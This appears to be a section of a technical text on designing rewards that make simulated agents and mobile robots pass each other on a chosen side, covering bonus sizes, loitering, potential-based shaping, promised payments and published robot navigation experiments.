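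Ho and colleagues then compared three models of what the players had learned, which described an agent's row relative to its goal, to the entrances or to the other agent. The best-fitting mixture was 79% goal, 21% entrances and 0% other agent. This is fairly good evidence about small grid worlds, but the players may have relied on landmarks because they could see the whole map, whereas people who meet in a corridor see mostly each other.

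A compromise is to define the side by each agent's direction of travel, as the right-hand row does on the grid. The feature then needs a corridor with two edges, but it works for traffic in both directions. If the program checks it only during a pass, it does not affect a lone agent.

### Rewarding the right or penalising the left

If there are only two sides and every encounter ends in a pass, a reward of 1 for the right and a penalty of 1 for the left lead to the same choice, because switching from the reward to the penalty subtracts 1 from every outcome.

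When the corridor has a middle row, penalizing the left-hand row has a different effect from rewarding the right-hand row. The penalty leaves three successful combinations unpunished, the three in which each agent has the other on its left. It keeps agents out of the left-hand row without drawing them all the way to the right. That may be all a designer wants in a wide corridor, where an agent already clear of its partner has no reason to move further over.

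A bonus for passing on the right and a penalty for passing on the left also differ if agents can affect how often they meet. Suppose the program gives the bonus of 1 every time the two agents draw level, instead of once per round. After passing, they can each take a step back, draw level again and collect another bonus, once every two steps. Doing this forever is worth 0.95 / (1 − 0.95²), or about 9.74, to each agent, while going on to the goal from that point is worth only 9.03. The pair would therefore spend the rest of the round stepping back and forth. A penalty for passing on the left never gives agents a reason to pass each other again.

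Penalties can instead make agents avoid the task. If agent A is alone in the hallway, with obstacles in the middle and bottom cells of the third column, it has to spend three steps in the top row, on its left, to get past them. When the penalty for each of those steps is more than about 2.86, A loses more reward on the detour than it gains from the goal, so it does best by standing still forever. The same can happen to robots that lose reward for entering a region on one side of a pedestrian, if that region is the only way through.

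### Paying at every step and the loitering problem

The norm term in Ho and colleagues' formula depends on the state, so the agent receives it on every step for which the feature is true. This is easy to program because the programmer doesn't have to define a pass or record whether one has happened. However, an agent can earn more by staying in its right-hand row than by finishing.

Let *w* be the payment per step. An agent that stays in its right-hand row for ever receives

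*w* + 0.95*w* + 0.95²*w* + … = *w* / (1 − 0.95) = 20*w*.

Suppose A is in the bottom row directly below its goal and B is directly above its own. If both move now, each receives 10. If both wait forever, each receives 20*w*. Waiting is better once *w* exceeds 10 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.5. The agents therefore finish when *w* is 0.4 a step, because waiting forever is worth only 8, but never finish when *w* is 0.6, because waiting is then worth 12.

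The limit is the same for a short delay. Waiting one step and then finishing is worth *w* + 9.5, which exceeds 10 when *w* is above 0.5. An agent that finds it worthwhile to wait one step will find the next step worthwhile too, so it will keep waiting indefinitely. For a goal worth *G* and a discount factor γ, the limit is *G*(1 − γ), which shrinks as the agent becomes more patient. At γ = 0.99, the limit for a goal worth 10 is only 0.1 per step.

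If the agents share the norm term, as in Ho and colleagues' model, each agent also receives the bonus for its partner's position. When both agents are in their right-hand rows, each receives 2*w* per step, which halves the limit on *w* to 0.25. Ho and colleagues' simulated agents considered weights of −1, 0 and 1. With a goal worth 10, a weight of 1 would be four times the limit.

Bonuses below the limit can still distort the plan. An agent that meets nobody can reach its goal in four steps, which is worth 8.57. Walking along its right-hand row takes six steps and is worth 7.74 plus five bonuses. The detour is better once the bonus *w* exceeds about 0.18, so at 0.2 a step the agent follows the wall even when the corridor is empty. This would be useful in some buildings because it keeps the middle clear for someone who appears suddenly, but the designer should choose it deliberately.

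Giving the bonus once per encounter avoids all of this, but it requires an extra entry in the state. A bonus of 0.01 per step is still useful for breaking ties in timing, since it is far below all these limits. In either case, the designer should count arrivals separately. A pair that loiters gets a higher total reward than a pair that finishes, so the failure would look like progress on a graph of total reward.

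### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell proposed a general remedy for loitering in 1999. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, gives a compact account of it. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which is high for states that look promising. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s*′, it receives the extra reward

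*F*(*s*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

The agent gains reward when it moves to a state of higher potential and loses that reward when it leaves, so no cycle of states brings a net gain.

On the hallway grid, let Φ be 1 when A is in the bottom row and 0 otherwise. A then receives the following extra rewards on its usual route along the bottom.

| Step | A's move | Extra reward | Discounted to the start |
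|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | down into the bottom row | 0.95 − 0 = 0.95 | 0.950 |
| 2 to 5 | along the bottom row | 0.95 − 1 = −0.05 each | −0.176 in total |
| 6 | up to the goal | 0 − 1 = −1 | −0.774 |
| | | **Total** | **0** |

A receives almost the whole reward at once for stepping aside, then gradually loses it. If it stays in the bottom row forever, it loses 0.05 on every step, and the total is also 0. This is because Φ of each intermediate state enters the sum twice, with a plus sign on arrival and a minus sign on departure, so the two cancel. Only −Φ of the starting state is left, and that is the same for every route.

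Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extend this argument to several agents. When the other agents' policies are fixed, shaping changes the value of each of an agent's policies by the same amount, so its best replies stay the same. This is true of every agent, so the Nash equilibria also stay the same, no matter how many agents receive shaping or whether their potentials differ. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, also prove this, along with a converse that any extra reward on state changes without this form may alter the equilibria of some game.

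The guarantee is a drawback for anyone who wants to set a convention. Potential-based shaping changes the value of all six row combinations by the same amount, so an exact planner that receives only this shaping still rates them equally and has no added reason to keep right.

The passing bonus has to break the guarantee because it is meant to make one combination better than the others. According to *ARMS* (2026), a new reward also leaves the equilibria unchanged in games without random transitions if it ranks whole courses of play in the same order as the old one. The bonus fails this condition too, because it ranks a pass on the right above a pass on the left, where the two used to tie. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that arbitrary shaping for individual agents can change their incentives and stabilise undesirable conventions. A passing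 bonus changes incentives deliberately, which is why its designer needs the checks for loitering.

Learners, however, may reach any one of several equilibria, and shaping can influence which. Wiewiora proves that a Q-learner with potential-based shaping behaves exactly like one without it whose starting estimates are higher by Φ(*s*) in each state. A single learner will usually correct bad starting estimates in time, but when several agents learn together, those estimates change what each agent tries, and therefore what its partners experience and learn.

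Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a small game. The first agent chooses between a safe branch, with a reward of 9, and a branch where the two agents must match. The reward there is 10 if they match and -10 if they don't. The researchers trained pairs of Q-learners for 100,000 episodes and repeated each condition 100 times.

| Extra reward | What the pairs learned |
|---|---|
| none | the best outcome, matching, in 72% of cases |
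| potential favouring a match | matching in 100% |
| potential favouring a mismatch | the safe branch, almost always |
| ordinary reward for a mismatch | mismatching |

The bad potential drove the pairs away from the best outcome altogether, but it could not make them settle on mismatching, because mismatching is not an equilibrium of the original game. An ordinary reward of 30 for reaching the mismatch state did make them settle there. The experiment has only two agents and a handful of states, so the percentages will not carry over to a corridor, but the difference between the two kinds of reward follows from the proofs.

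For passing, a potential that is higher on the right can steer learners towards the right, because "both keep right" is already one of their equilibria. This only works if an encounter has intermediate states. In the two-by-two game, each encounter begins in one state and ends immediately, so the extra reward is the same whichever side the agent picks. On the grid, the potential rewards A for stepping down several moves before the pass, when a learner rewarded only at the goal cannot yet tell that the move was useful.

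Designers still use the method for this kind of early guidance. *MARS-RA* (2026), a training method for teams of agents, builds its potential from estimates of how much each agent contributes. These estimates change during training, so MARS-RA relies on earlier proofs that a changing potential still preserves the equilibria. A passing bonus makes keeping right the best plan, and a designer can likewise add a potential to help learners find that plan sooner.

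The guarantee depends on Φ being 0 in every state that ends the game, as Lu and colleagues require, and a designer can break this rule by accident. Suppose the designer sets Φ to 1 once the agents have passed on the right and forgets to reset it at the goal. Nothing then cancels the last potential, so a six-step round with a pass on the right earns an extra 0.95⁶, or about 0.74, while one with a pass on the left earns nothing extra. The bonus, meant only to guide learning, now changes the game by rewarding a pass on the right.

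## Setting the size of the bonus

On the hallway grid, a passing bonus worth a tenth of the reward for arriving was enough to settle which side the agents passed on. The upper and lower limits on the bonus are easier to work out in the two-by-two game, where each agent makes a single choice. Passing is still worth 1 and blocking 0, but each agent now also receives a bonus *b* whenever it keeps right, whether or not the two get past each other.

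| | B keeps right | B keeps left |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps right** | 1 + *b*, 1 + *b* | *b*, 0 |
| **A keeps left** | 0, *b* | 1, 1 |

The thresholds below follow from this table by direct calculation and come from no published source.

### Thresholds for a joint planner and a best responder

A joint planner chooses the outcome with the highest total payoff. Both agents keeping right is worth 2 + 2*b*, both keeping left is worth 2, and blocking each other is worth *b*. Any *b* above 0 makes keeping right the single best outcome, so a bonus of 0.001 works as well as a bonus of 1. A very large bonus can do harm if one agent can't keep right. Suppose a parked trolley forces B to keep left. Sending A left is then worth 2 and sending A right is worth *b*, so if *b* is above 2, the planner sends A right and the agents block each other.

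For a best responder that expects its partner to keep right with probability *p*, keeping right is worth

*p*(1 + *b*) + (1 − *p*)*b* = *p* + *b*,

and keeping left is worth 1 − *p*. Keeping right is the better reply when *p* exceeds (1 − *b*)/2.

| Bonus *b* | Keep right if *p* exceeds | Is "both keep left" an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | yes |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | yes |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | yes |
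| 0.9 | 0.05 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | yes, but no longer strict |
| above 1 | (always keep right) | no |

The agents' starting point matters at least as much as the size of the bonus. An agent that knows nothing about its partner and sets *p* at ½ keeps right at any positive bonus. An agent that is sure its partner keeps left needs a much larger bonus to switch, because it loses 1 by switching alone and gains only *b*. Two best responders that have settled on the left therefore stay there until *b* reaches 1, a thousand times the bonus that would be enough for a joint planner.

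The threshold is also the tipping point for a population that learns from its own payoffs. With a bonus of 0.2, keeping right spreads once more than 40% of the population does it, compared with 50% without a bonus.

Raising the bonus above 1 gets best responders off the left, but it also makes keeping right dominant, meaning that it is the best choice whatever the partner does. Suppose *b* is 1.2 and A meets someone who always keeps left. A would receive 1 for moving left and passing, but 1.2 for keeping right and blocking the way, so it walks into its partner every time. A designer who tests a fleet of such agents only with each other will miss this problem, because they all keep right and pass.

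The limit is 1 only because a pass is worth exactly 1 more than a failure. If the difference is *D*, the threshold for *p* is ½ − *b*/(2*D*), and keeping right becomes dominant when *b* exceeds *D*. If an agent receives −9 for a collision, *D* is 10, and a bonus of 0.2 lowers the threshold only from 0.50 to 0.49. If the partner soon gives way, so that blocking it causes only a short delay, *D* might be 0.05. The same bonus is then four times the limit, and the agent does best by keeping right and waiting for the partner to move.

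### Paying only when both keep right

The designer can prevent keeping right from becoming a dominant strategy by paying the bonus only if both agents keep right. Keeping right is then worth *p*(1 + *b*), because an agent that blocks its partner receives nothing. Keeping left is still worth 1 − *p*, so keeping right is better when *p* exceeds 1/(2 + *b*). At *b* = 0.2 the threshold is about 0.45, compared with 0.40 for the unconditional bonus.

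If the agent is certain that its partner will keep left, it gets 1 for keeping left and 0 for keeping right, however large *b* is. No finite bonus of this kind therefore makes keeping right a dominant strategy. The agent always matches a partner whose side it is sure of, which is what a robot among strangers should do.

However, a conditional bonus is weaker than an unconditional one. Lowering the threshold to 0.40 requires a bonus of 0.5 rather than 0.2, and lowering it to 0.10 requires a bonus of 8. "Both keep left" also remains a strict equilibrium however large the conditional bonus is, so agents that start there and always play a best response never leave.

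The bonus on the hallway grid was close to this conditional form, because an agent could not earn it by blocking its partner.

### Promising a payment that nobody collects

A designer can instead pay an agent only when its partner fails to comply. If everyone complies, the designer pays nothing. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2004), in *K-Implementation*, work out when such promises are enough to secure compliance. They consider an interested party who cannot change the rules of a game, forbid any action or fine anyone, but can promise the players extra money depending on what they all do.

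In one example, two agents each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. An agent alone on the fast one gets 6, and an agent alone on the slow one gets 4. If they choose the same provider, each gets half as much, 3 on the fast one or 2 on the slow one. The interested party promises to pay agent 1 10 if both choose the fast provider, and agent 2 the same amount if both choose the slow one. Agent 1 now does better on the fast provider and agent 2 on the slow one, whatever the other does, so they choose different providers and the interested party pays nothing.

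The general theorem is that promises can make an outcome dominant at zero cost exactly when that outcome is already a Nash equilibrium. "Dominant" has a slightly weaker meaning here than before: each agent's action must be at least as good as every alternative whatever the others do, and strictly better in at least one case.

The proof fits in a few lines. Let *z* be the desired outcome. Paying an agent for anything other than its part in *z* would only make *z* less attractive, so all promises can be for playing that part. For each combination of actions by the others, the promise must cover whatever the agent could have gained by doing something else. If some of the others deviate, this may be a large sum, but nobody collects it, because their parts in *z* are dominant too. The only sum that actually falls due is the one for the case in which everyone complies. Added over all agents, the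 price of *z* is

*k*(*z*) = Σᵢ (the most that agent *i* could gain by leaving *z* alone).

By definition, this price is 0 for an equilibrium and positive for any other outcome. For example, making A keep right and B keep left would require paying each agent 1 per encounter, because each could gain 1 by switching sides and getting past.

Monderer and Tennenholtz's theorem applies directly to passing, though they do not discuss that case. "Both keep right" is an equilibrium without any bonus, so its price is 0. The designer promises 1 to an agent that keeps right while the other keeps left, and nothing otherwise.

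| | B keeps right | B keeps left |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps right** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **A keeps left** | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

With a promised bonus of 1, if B keeps right, A gets 1 for keeping right and 0 for keeping left. If B keeps left, A gets 1 either way. Keeping right is therefore weakly dominant, and when both agents do it, neither collects the bonus. Because of the tie when B keeps left, "both keep left" is still a weak equilibrium. Raising the bonus to 1.1 breaks the tie, and it still pays out nothing if both agents keep right.

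The promise is the most dangerous of the three schemes for a robot that will meet strangers, because it compensates an agent when it blocks its partner. An agent with a promise of 1.1 walks into anyone who keeps left, just as it would with an unconditional bonus above 1. In all three schemes, keeping right is better when *p*(1 + *r*) exceeds (1 − *p*)(1 − *m*), where *r* is what an agent that keeps right receives when its partner does too, and *m* is what it receives when its partner keeps left.

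| When the program pays | Keep right if *p* exceeds | Threshold at a payment of 0.2 | Right is dominant once the payment exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| whenever the agent keeps right | (1 − *b*)/2 | 0.40 | 1 |
| only if the partner also keeps right | 1/(2 + *b*) | 0.45 | no finite amount |
| only if the partner keeps left | (1 − *b*)/(2 − *b*) | 0.44 | 1 |

The promise also has an upper limit. If it is 3, a joint planner sends A right and B left, because the pair earns 3 in total when blocked and only 2 when they pass. Two separate agents that share their winnings would do the same. Monderer and Tennenholtz list this kind of collusion as an open problem, along with system failures that make the interested party pay offers it had hoped not to pay.

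### What the promise assumes

The theorem explicitly assumes that the interested party can observe which actions the agents chose, and that the agents believe the party will pay. It also assumes that agents avoid dominated actions, but not that they expect each other to be rational.

The payer can usually observe agents in a corridor, but may not know everything they know. Monderer and Tennenholtz give a game in which each player receives a private signal, and show that no payments, however large, can make a particular equilibrium dominant. The payer would have to favour one action after one signal and the opposite action after another, without knowing which signal the player had received. A designer has a similar problem if the agents can detect a wet floor on the right-hand side but the designer's program cannot.

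A planner that has the promised bonus written into its reward believes the promise automatically, but a learner finds out about the bonus only by collecting it, so the designer has to expect some payments during training. Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) study how much a mediator has to pay in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*. They assume only that the players have no regret, which means that, averaged over many rounds, no player does noticeably worse than it would have with the best fixed strategy in hindsight.

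Zhang and colleagues' payment rule starts from the same promise to pay 1 to a player that complies when some other player does not. This makes complying weakly dominant, but a weakly dominant action may tie with others, so learners need not settle on it. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a small bonus α for complying in every case, which makes compliance beat every alternative by at least α. A larger α makes learners comply sooner but costs more, and they balance the two by reducing α as the number of rounds grows. For common learning methods, the guaranteed bounds on the average payment and on the distance from the target both shrink with the fourth root of the number of rounds, so halving them takes 16 times as many rounds. In the passing game, the mediator could drop α and promise 1.1, because "both keep right" is already a strict equilibrium.

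The average payment can shrink toward zero, but no fixed total budget can guarantee that the players reach the equilibrium the mediator wants. Zhang and colleagues prove this with a two-player coordination game in which learners can use up any fixed budget and then settle on the other equilibrium while still having no regret. This limit matters more to a city that wants to pay delivery companies to keep their robots on the right than to a designer who pays in simulated reward, which costs nothing.

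Games with several moves are harder to steer, because the mediator sees only what the players did, not what they would have done in situations they never reached. For any fixed cap on the payment per round, Zhang and colleagues construct a game in which steering fails. The number of players in that game grows with the cap, so the result does not rule out steering two agents in a corridor. Zhang and colleagues also show that steering works in general if the cap can rise with the length of play.

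All of this assumes that the designer knows the agents' payoffs. It knows them for its own robots, but another maker's robots may have a different *D*. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) points out that a principal who does not know the payoffs cannot know in advance which outcome to aim for. Passing is easier because either side will do, so the unknown payoffs affect only the size of the bonus. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) shows that a mediator can learn the unknown payoff differences from observed outcomes while it steers the agents, and that its average payment still goes to zero. This guarantee requires agents that learn separately in each context the mediator announces, which another maker's robots might not do.

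### When several outcomes would do

The price formula is easy to compute for a single outcome, such as "everyone keeps right", but the problem is harder for a designer who would accept any of several outcomes. Monderer and Tennenholtz claimed that finding the cheapest promises for a set of outcomes is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly as the games grow. Their proof contained an error, but Chen, Haydn and colleagues proved in *Game Implementation* (2022) that the problem is NP-hard even with two players and a budget of zero. Most of the difficulty is in deciding, for each unwanted action, which acceptable action should dominate it.

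Chen and colleagues show that with many players, the problem stays NP-hard even when each player has only two strategies and a payoff that depends on just three others. A fleet in which each robot chooses left or right and meets three neighbours has this form. Naming one side for the whole fleet avoids the search.

Chen and colleagues also extend the zero-cost theorem to sets in which each player has its own list of acceptable actions. Promises can keep all players to their lists at no cost exactly when, for every action off a player's list, some action on it does at least as well against everything on the other players' lists. On the hallway grid without a bonus, the lists "middle or bottom row" for A and "middle or top row" for B pass this test, because A's bottom row succeeds against both of B's rows and B's top row succeeds against both of A's. A set that passes can still be a poor target,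 since these lists also permit both agents to take the middle row and collide.

### Weighing the bonus against a detour

So far both sides have been equally easy to reach. Suppose instead that keeping right takes A three extra steps, each with a penalty of 0.1, and that B will accept either side. Passing on the right is then worth 1 + *b* − 0.3 to A, and passing on the left is worth 1. With a bonus below 0.3, A keeps left, which is the better choice because the detour takes time and passing on the left works just as well. These numbers are illustrative.

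If B's choice is uncertain, the detour raises A's threshold for *p* to (1 − *b* + 0.3)/2. At a bonus of 0.2 this is 0.55, so an undecided A now keeps left. Even without a bonus, A takes the detour once it is more than 65% confident that B will keep right, because losing 0.3 is better than risking the whole pass. An established convention can therefore keep A on the right even when the bonus alone would not justify the detour.

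A joint planner adds up both agents' bonuses. If only A has to make the detour, the planner compares 2*b* with 0.3 and keeps both agents on the right once *b* exceeds 0.15. If both have to make the detour, the threshold for *b* is 0.3 again.

If its partner will match either side, the longest detour an agent will accept to keep right, in steps, is the bonus divided by the penalty per step. With a penalty of 0.1 per step, a bonus of 0.25 is enough for a two-step detour but not a three-step one. A bonus between two multiples of the penalty works best, because a bonus of exactly 0.2 would make a two-step detour tie with no detour.

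From the off-centre start on the hallway grid, the planner has both agents pass on the left when the bonus is below about 0.90. Between 0.90 and 0.95 it puts only B in its right-hand row, and above 0.95 it puts both agents in theirs. The bonus was set to 1, so reducing it by a tenth would have changed the plan.

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) describes a way to avoid the weighing, so nobody has to choose *b*. The agent has a second reward function that contains only punishments for breaking norms. The aim is to find, among the policies that do best on this second reward, the one that does best on the task. The drawback is that the agent will take a detour of any length to avoid a violation. In the earlier example of a hallway whose only open route runs along the left, it would stand still forever, even if the punishment were tiny.

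### A procedure for choosing *b*

For an unconditional bonus, the designer can proceed as follows.

1. **Work out *D*.** Express the difference between a pass and a failure in the units of the task reward, using the cheapest failure the agents are likely to meet.
2. **Set the detours.** Decide on the longest detour an agent should make to keep right and the shortest one it should refuse. The bonus must lie between their costs.
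3. **Check the starting expectations.** If a best responder may begin with an estimate as low as *p*₀ that its partner keeps right, the bonus must exceed *D*(1 − 2*p*₀). A joint planner does not need this step.
4. **Decide when to give way.** If an agent should move left once the probability that its partner keeps left passes *q*, the bonus can be at most *D*(2*q* − 1). This is always below *D* unless *q* is 1.
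5. **Pick a value inside all the limits.** If the program pays at every step, the limit on loitering applies as well.
6. **Test it.** Run the agents from off-centre starts and against a partner that always keeps left, and count arrivals, not total reward.

Suppose *D* is 1, a step costs 0.1, and agents should make detours of two steps but not three. The bonus must then lie between 0.2 and 0.3. If agents start with *p* of at least 0.4, the bonus must exceed 0.2, and if they should give way at *q* = 0.7, it can be at most 0.4. A bonus of 0.25 meets all of these conditions. If keeping right takes no extra steps, an agent does so when *p* is above 0.375. If it takes two extra steps, *p* must be above 0.475, so agents that start at 0.4 will keep left there until they have seen more partners keep right.

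Sometimes no bonus satisfies both step 3 and step 4. If agents start out 90% sure that others keep left, step 3 requires a bonus above 0.8, but step 4 allows only 0.4. Giving the bonus only when both agents keep right would protect partners who keep left, but the bonus would then have to exceed 8. The designer can instead change the agents' expectations by training them with partners that keep right. If those expectations come from people or robots that the designer does not control, it is better to reward keeping left, since agents that already expect others to keep left need almost no bonus.

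## Training robots with a passing-side penalty and measuring the result

A robot among pedestrians can move in any direction at almost any speed, so its designer cannot use the hallway grid planner's method of listing every state and working backwards from the goal. Chen, Everett and colleagues (2017), in *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained a neural network, using a penalty to make it pass on the right. Later robotics work has built on their method.

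Chen and colleagues started from their earlier system, CADRL, in which simulated agents learn from reward to reach their goals quickly without colliding. CADRL has no rule about which side to pass on, but in a symmetrical test two of its agents passed on the right. They still did so when one started slightly off-centre, but switched sides when the offset was large enough to make passing on the left shorter. Two agents of different sizes and speeds preferred to pass on the left. The researchers could not control these habits, which depended largely on the network's starting weights and the random cases it trained on.

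### Specifying what not to do

Other researchers had tried to make robots copy people by matching statistics of human paths, such as the smallest distance a walker keeps from others, but these statistics vary from person to person and even between runs of the same scenario. It is also hard to specify when a walker should begin to turn, or by how much, and much easier to specify a violation, such as an oncoming person close ahead on the wrong side. Chen and colleagues therefore penalise violations and let the network find an efficient path that avoids them.

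The definition of a violation can be rough, because it only has to favour one of two otherwise equal sides. The robots learn the details of the manoeuvre from the reward for arriving quickly, as on the grid.

### The three penalty regions

Each agent measures positions relative to the line from itself to its goal, so "ahead" means towards the goal and "right" means to the right of that line. Under right-handed rules, agents pass on the right and overtake on the left. To train these rules, the program subtracts a fixed penalty from an agent's reward at every step where its nearest neighbour fits one of three descriptions.

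| Encounter | Where the other agent is | How it is moving |
|---|---|---|
| Passing | 1 to 4 m ahead and up to 2 m to the right | in roughly the opposite direction (headings differ by more than 135°) |
| Overtaking | up to 3 m ahead and up to 1 m to the left | in roughly the same direction (within 45°), but more slowly |
| Crossing | less than 2 m away | from left to right, at 45° to 135° to the agent's own heading |

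The crossing region has a further condition on the two agents' relative velocity.

An oncoming agent ahead and to the right will pass on the right unless one of the two changes course. If the penalised agent moves far enough to its right, the other agent ends up on its left and the penalty stops. There is no penalty for an oncoming agent more than 2 m to the right, presumably because the two are not in each other's way. The passing penalty also applies only while the agent's goal is more than 3 m away, so an agent that has nearly arrived does not have to swerve.

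The paper does not give the size of the penalty, so readers cannot check it against the limits worked out in the previous section.

### Training and mirroring

The network estimates how good a situation is for an agent, and the agent picks the velocity with the best combination of immediate reward and estimated value. All agents in training use the same network, so each one trains with others that choose velocities the same way.

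1. Train the network on a ready-made set of trajectories to give it reasonable starting estimates.
2. Draw a random case with two to four agents, and let them move according to the current network, with occasional random actions.
3. With some probability, mirror all the resulting trajectories, so that left becomes right.
4. Compute the value of each situation along the trajectories, including any penalties, and store the results. Keep trajectories that ended in a collision in a separate store.
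5. Draw examples from both stores and adjust the network towards their values.
6. Go back to step 2.

The separate store is useful because at least 90% of the random cases were easy cases in which an agent could travel almost straight to its goal. Without the store, the network would train on few examples of the encounters it handles badly.

A trajectory can be a few hundred steps long, so occasional random actions rarely add up to a complete pass on the other side. A network that starts out passing on the left may therefore never learn to avoid the penalty by passing on the right. Mirroring turns one of its left-hand passes into a right-hand pass, and the program computes the value of that pass without the penalty. Chen and colleagues found that policies trained without mirroring could still pass on the wrong side after 2,000 episodes, while the policy trained with it passed on the correct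 side in every validation case within 700.

The size of the penalty regions affected the speed of training. With regions 30% smaller, training took 1,250 episodes, and larger regions could make it unstable or stop it from converging. When training did converge, the size had little effect on the final policy, because the desired behaviour lies outside the regions. A designer can therefore start with small regions and enlarge them if training is too slow. Chen and colleagues repeated the training several times, and every run produced the intended convention in all the evaluation cases.

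### Results in simulation

Chen and colleagues trained three versions of a four-agent network: one with no side penalty, one with a left-handed penalty and one with a right-handed penalty. In perfectly symmetrical encounters, the two penalised versions always chose the correct side. The main test used 200 random cases, with mirror images included so that the cases favoured neither side. For comparison, they ran ORCA, a rule-based method that computes a collision-free velocity from the positions and velocities of nearby agents.

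In the table, "extra time" is the average delay compared with travelling straight to the goal at the preferred speed. The other columns give the percentages of left-handed and right-handed behaviour. Right-handed overtaking means overtaking on the left.

| Agents | Policy | Extra time | Passing | Crossing | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ORCA | 0.46 s | 45 / 55 | 51 / 49 | 50 / 50 |
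| 2 | no side penalty | 0.27 s | 10 / 90 | 32 / 68 | 63 / 37 |
| 2 | left-handed penalty | 0.30 s | 98 / 2 | 85 / 15 | 86 / 14 |
| 2 | right-handed penalty | 0.31 s | 2 / 98 | 15 / 85 | 17 / 83 |
| 4 | ORCA | 0.86 s | 46 / 54 | 50 / 50 | 48 / 52 |
| 4 | no side penalty | 0.44 s | 33 / 67 | 33 / 67 | 62 / 38 |
| 4 | left-handed penalty | 0.49 s | 83 / 17 | 67 / 33 | 73 / 27 |
| 4 | right-handed penalty | 0.46 s | 12 / 88 | 29 / 71 | 30 / 70 |

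Without a side penalty, pairs of agents already passed on the right 90% of the time, so the right-handed penalty added only 8 percentage points. The left-handed penalty is much better evidence that the method works, because it raised passing on the left from 10% to 98%. The unpenalised agents usually overtook on the right, as the left-handed rules require, so they mixed the two sets of rules. The right-handed penalty raised overtaking on the left from 37% to 83%.

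The penalised agents did not always comply because they were also trying to save time. Chen and colleagues report that compliance increased extra time by approximately 20%, but the averages for two agents give increases of about 15% for the right-handed policy and 11% for the left-handed one. The right-handed policy took 0.04 seconds longer on average, and its 90th-percentile extra time was 0.69 seconds instead of 0.54. The average minimum distance between agents rose slightly, from 0.189 to 0.199 m.

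The effect was weaker with four agents. The right-handed penalty raised right-handed crossing only from 67% to 71%, which could easily be chance in a test of this size. The effect may have been weaker because the penalty depends only on the nearest neighbour, and moving to the correct side of one agent can put a robot on the wrong side of another.

Chen and colleagues calculated these percentages by counting trajectories that broke the left-handed or the right-handed version of the rules for more than half a second, using the same regions as in training. The score therefore measures how well the agents learned to avoid those regions. A person watching might count the passes differently, because two agents can pass on the left without entering a region for that long. The two percentages always add up to 100, so they seem to exclude trajectories that broke neither version.

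### Ten runs among pedestrians

Chen and colleagues then put the right-handed policy on a wheeled robot in a busy university building. The robot detected pedestrians with a laser scanner and cameras, and chose a new velocity ten times a second. It drove to ten randomly generated goals, on average more than 50 m apart, at about 1.2 m/s, a normal walking speed. About ten students and tourists going about their day came within 2 m of it each minute, or roughly 70 close encounters in total if the robot kept up its speed. A safety driver walked about 5 m behind and never had to intervene.

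The runs show that a policy trained entirely on simulated copies of itself can work among real people. They provide little evidence of the penalty's effect, because Chen and colleagues tested no other policy on the robot for comparison and reported only that it generally respected the norms, without counting how often it passed on each side. A robot trained without the penalty might have behaved much the same, since the unpenalised policy already favoured the right in simulation and the pedestrians were used to keeping right.

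Ten runs are also too few to establish safety. Even if the driver had to intervene in one run out of ten on average, there would be about a 35% chance of seeing no interventions in ten runs.

### Later robots with norm rewards

The 2025 survey *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* lists penalties for breaking social norms among the standard reward terms in robot navigation. *SRL-ORCA* (Qin, Qin and colleagues, 2023) combines such a penalty with a safety check. A learned policy proposes a velocity, and a version of ORCA corrects any velocity that could lead to a collision.

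Their penalty depends on a zone around each robot that is wider on the right than on the left. While two robots' zones overlap, each robot loses 2 points per step. By the dimensions they give, two robots meeting head-on can avoid the penalty with about 25 cm between their centres if they pass on the right, but need about 36 cm if they pass on the left, so passing on the right is quicker. The zone also extends backwards on the right, which discourages other robots from overtaking on that side. Reaching the goal earns 80 points, so 40 steps of overlap, or 8 seconds, would cancel that reward.

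In a corridor with two robots, SRL-ORCA followed the rule in 94.6% of successful passes and in every successful overtaking manoeuvre. A version of ORCA for wheeled robots followed it in 48.4% and 49.8%, about what choosing sides at random would produce. That method had neither learning nor a norm reward, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. The learned policy without the safety check scored 92.8% and 100%, which suggests that the check contributed little to compliance. This policy had also trained with the norm reward, and Qin and colleagues did not test one trained without it. Such a test matters because learners can develop a side preference unaided, as the four-legged robots in *Asymmetric physics enables efficient learning in quadrupedal robot swarms* (2026) did when they learned to yield to the right.

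*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) compares two agents in a game between a pedestrian and a vehicle. One agent trained on the task reward alone. The other also received reward for norm-related qualities, such as making outcomes predictable, and performed better. None of these added rewards specifies a side to pass on, so the result supports norm rewards in general more than passing penalties in particular.

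A robot may also have to adapt to a convention after its main training. In *Performance-Preserving Online Adaptation in Social Navigation via Diffusion Steering*, Nagahisa, Matsumoto and colleagues (2026) start with a policy that turns random noise into actions. It can propose several good actions in the same situation, such as passing a pedestrian on either side. They leave this policy unchanged and train a second network to choose the noise, so the robot mostly selects among actions it already performs well. The robot earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, and loses 0.25 for a collision and 0.25 for failing to keep to the specified side of pedestrians.

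In a simulated corridor with five pedestrians, the robot learned to keep left or right without a lasting drop in its success rate. Nagahisa and colleagues then trained a physical robot for 500 episodes among virtual pedestrians. A rival method earned more total reward there, but it reached its goal safely much less often under the keep-left rule. They show sample trajectories for compliance with the passing rule but give no percentages, and they have not yet tested the robot among real people.

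The rules define left and right as seen from above, not from the robot's direction of travel. This works for one robot going down the corridor in one direction, but two robots meeting head-on under the same rule would both move toward the same wall.

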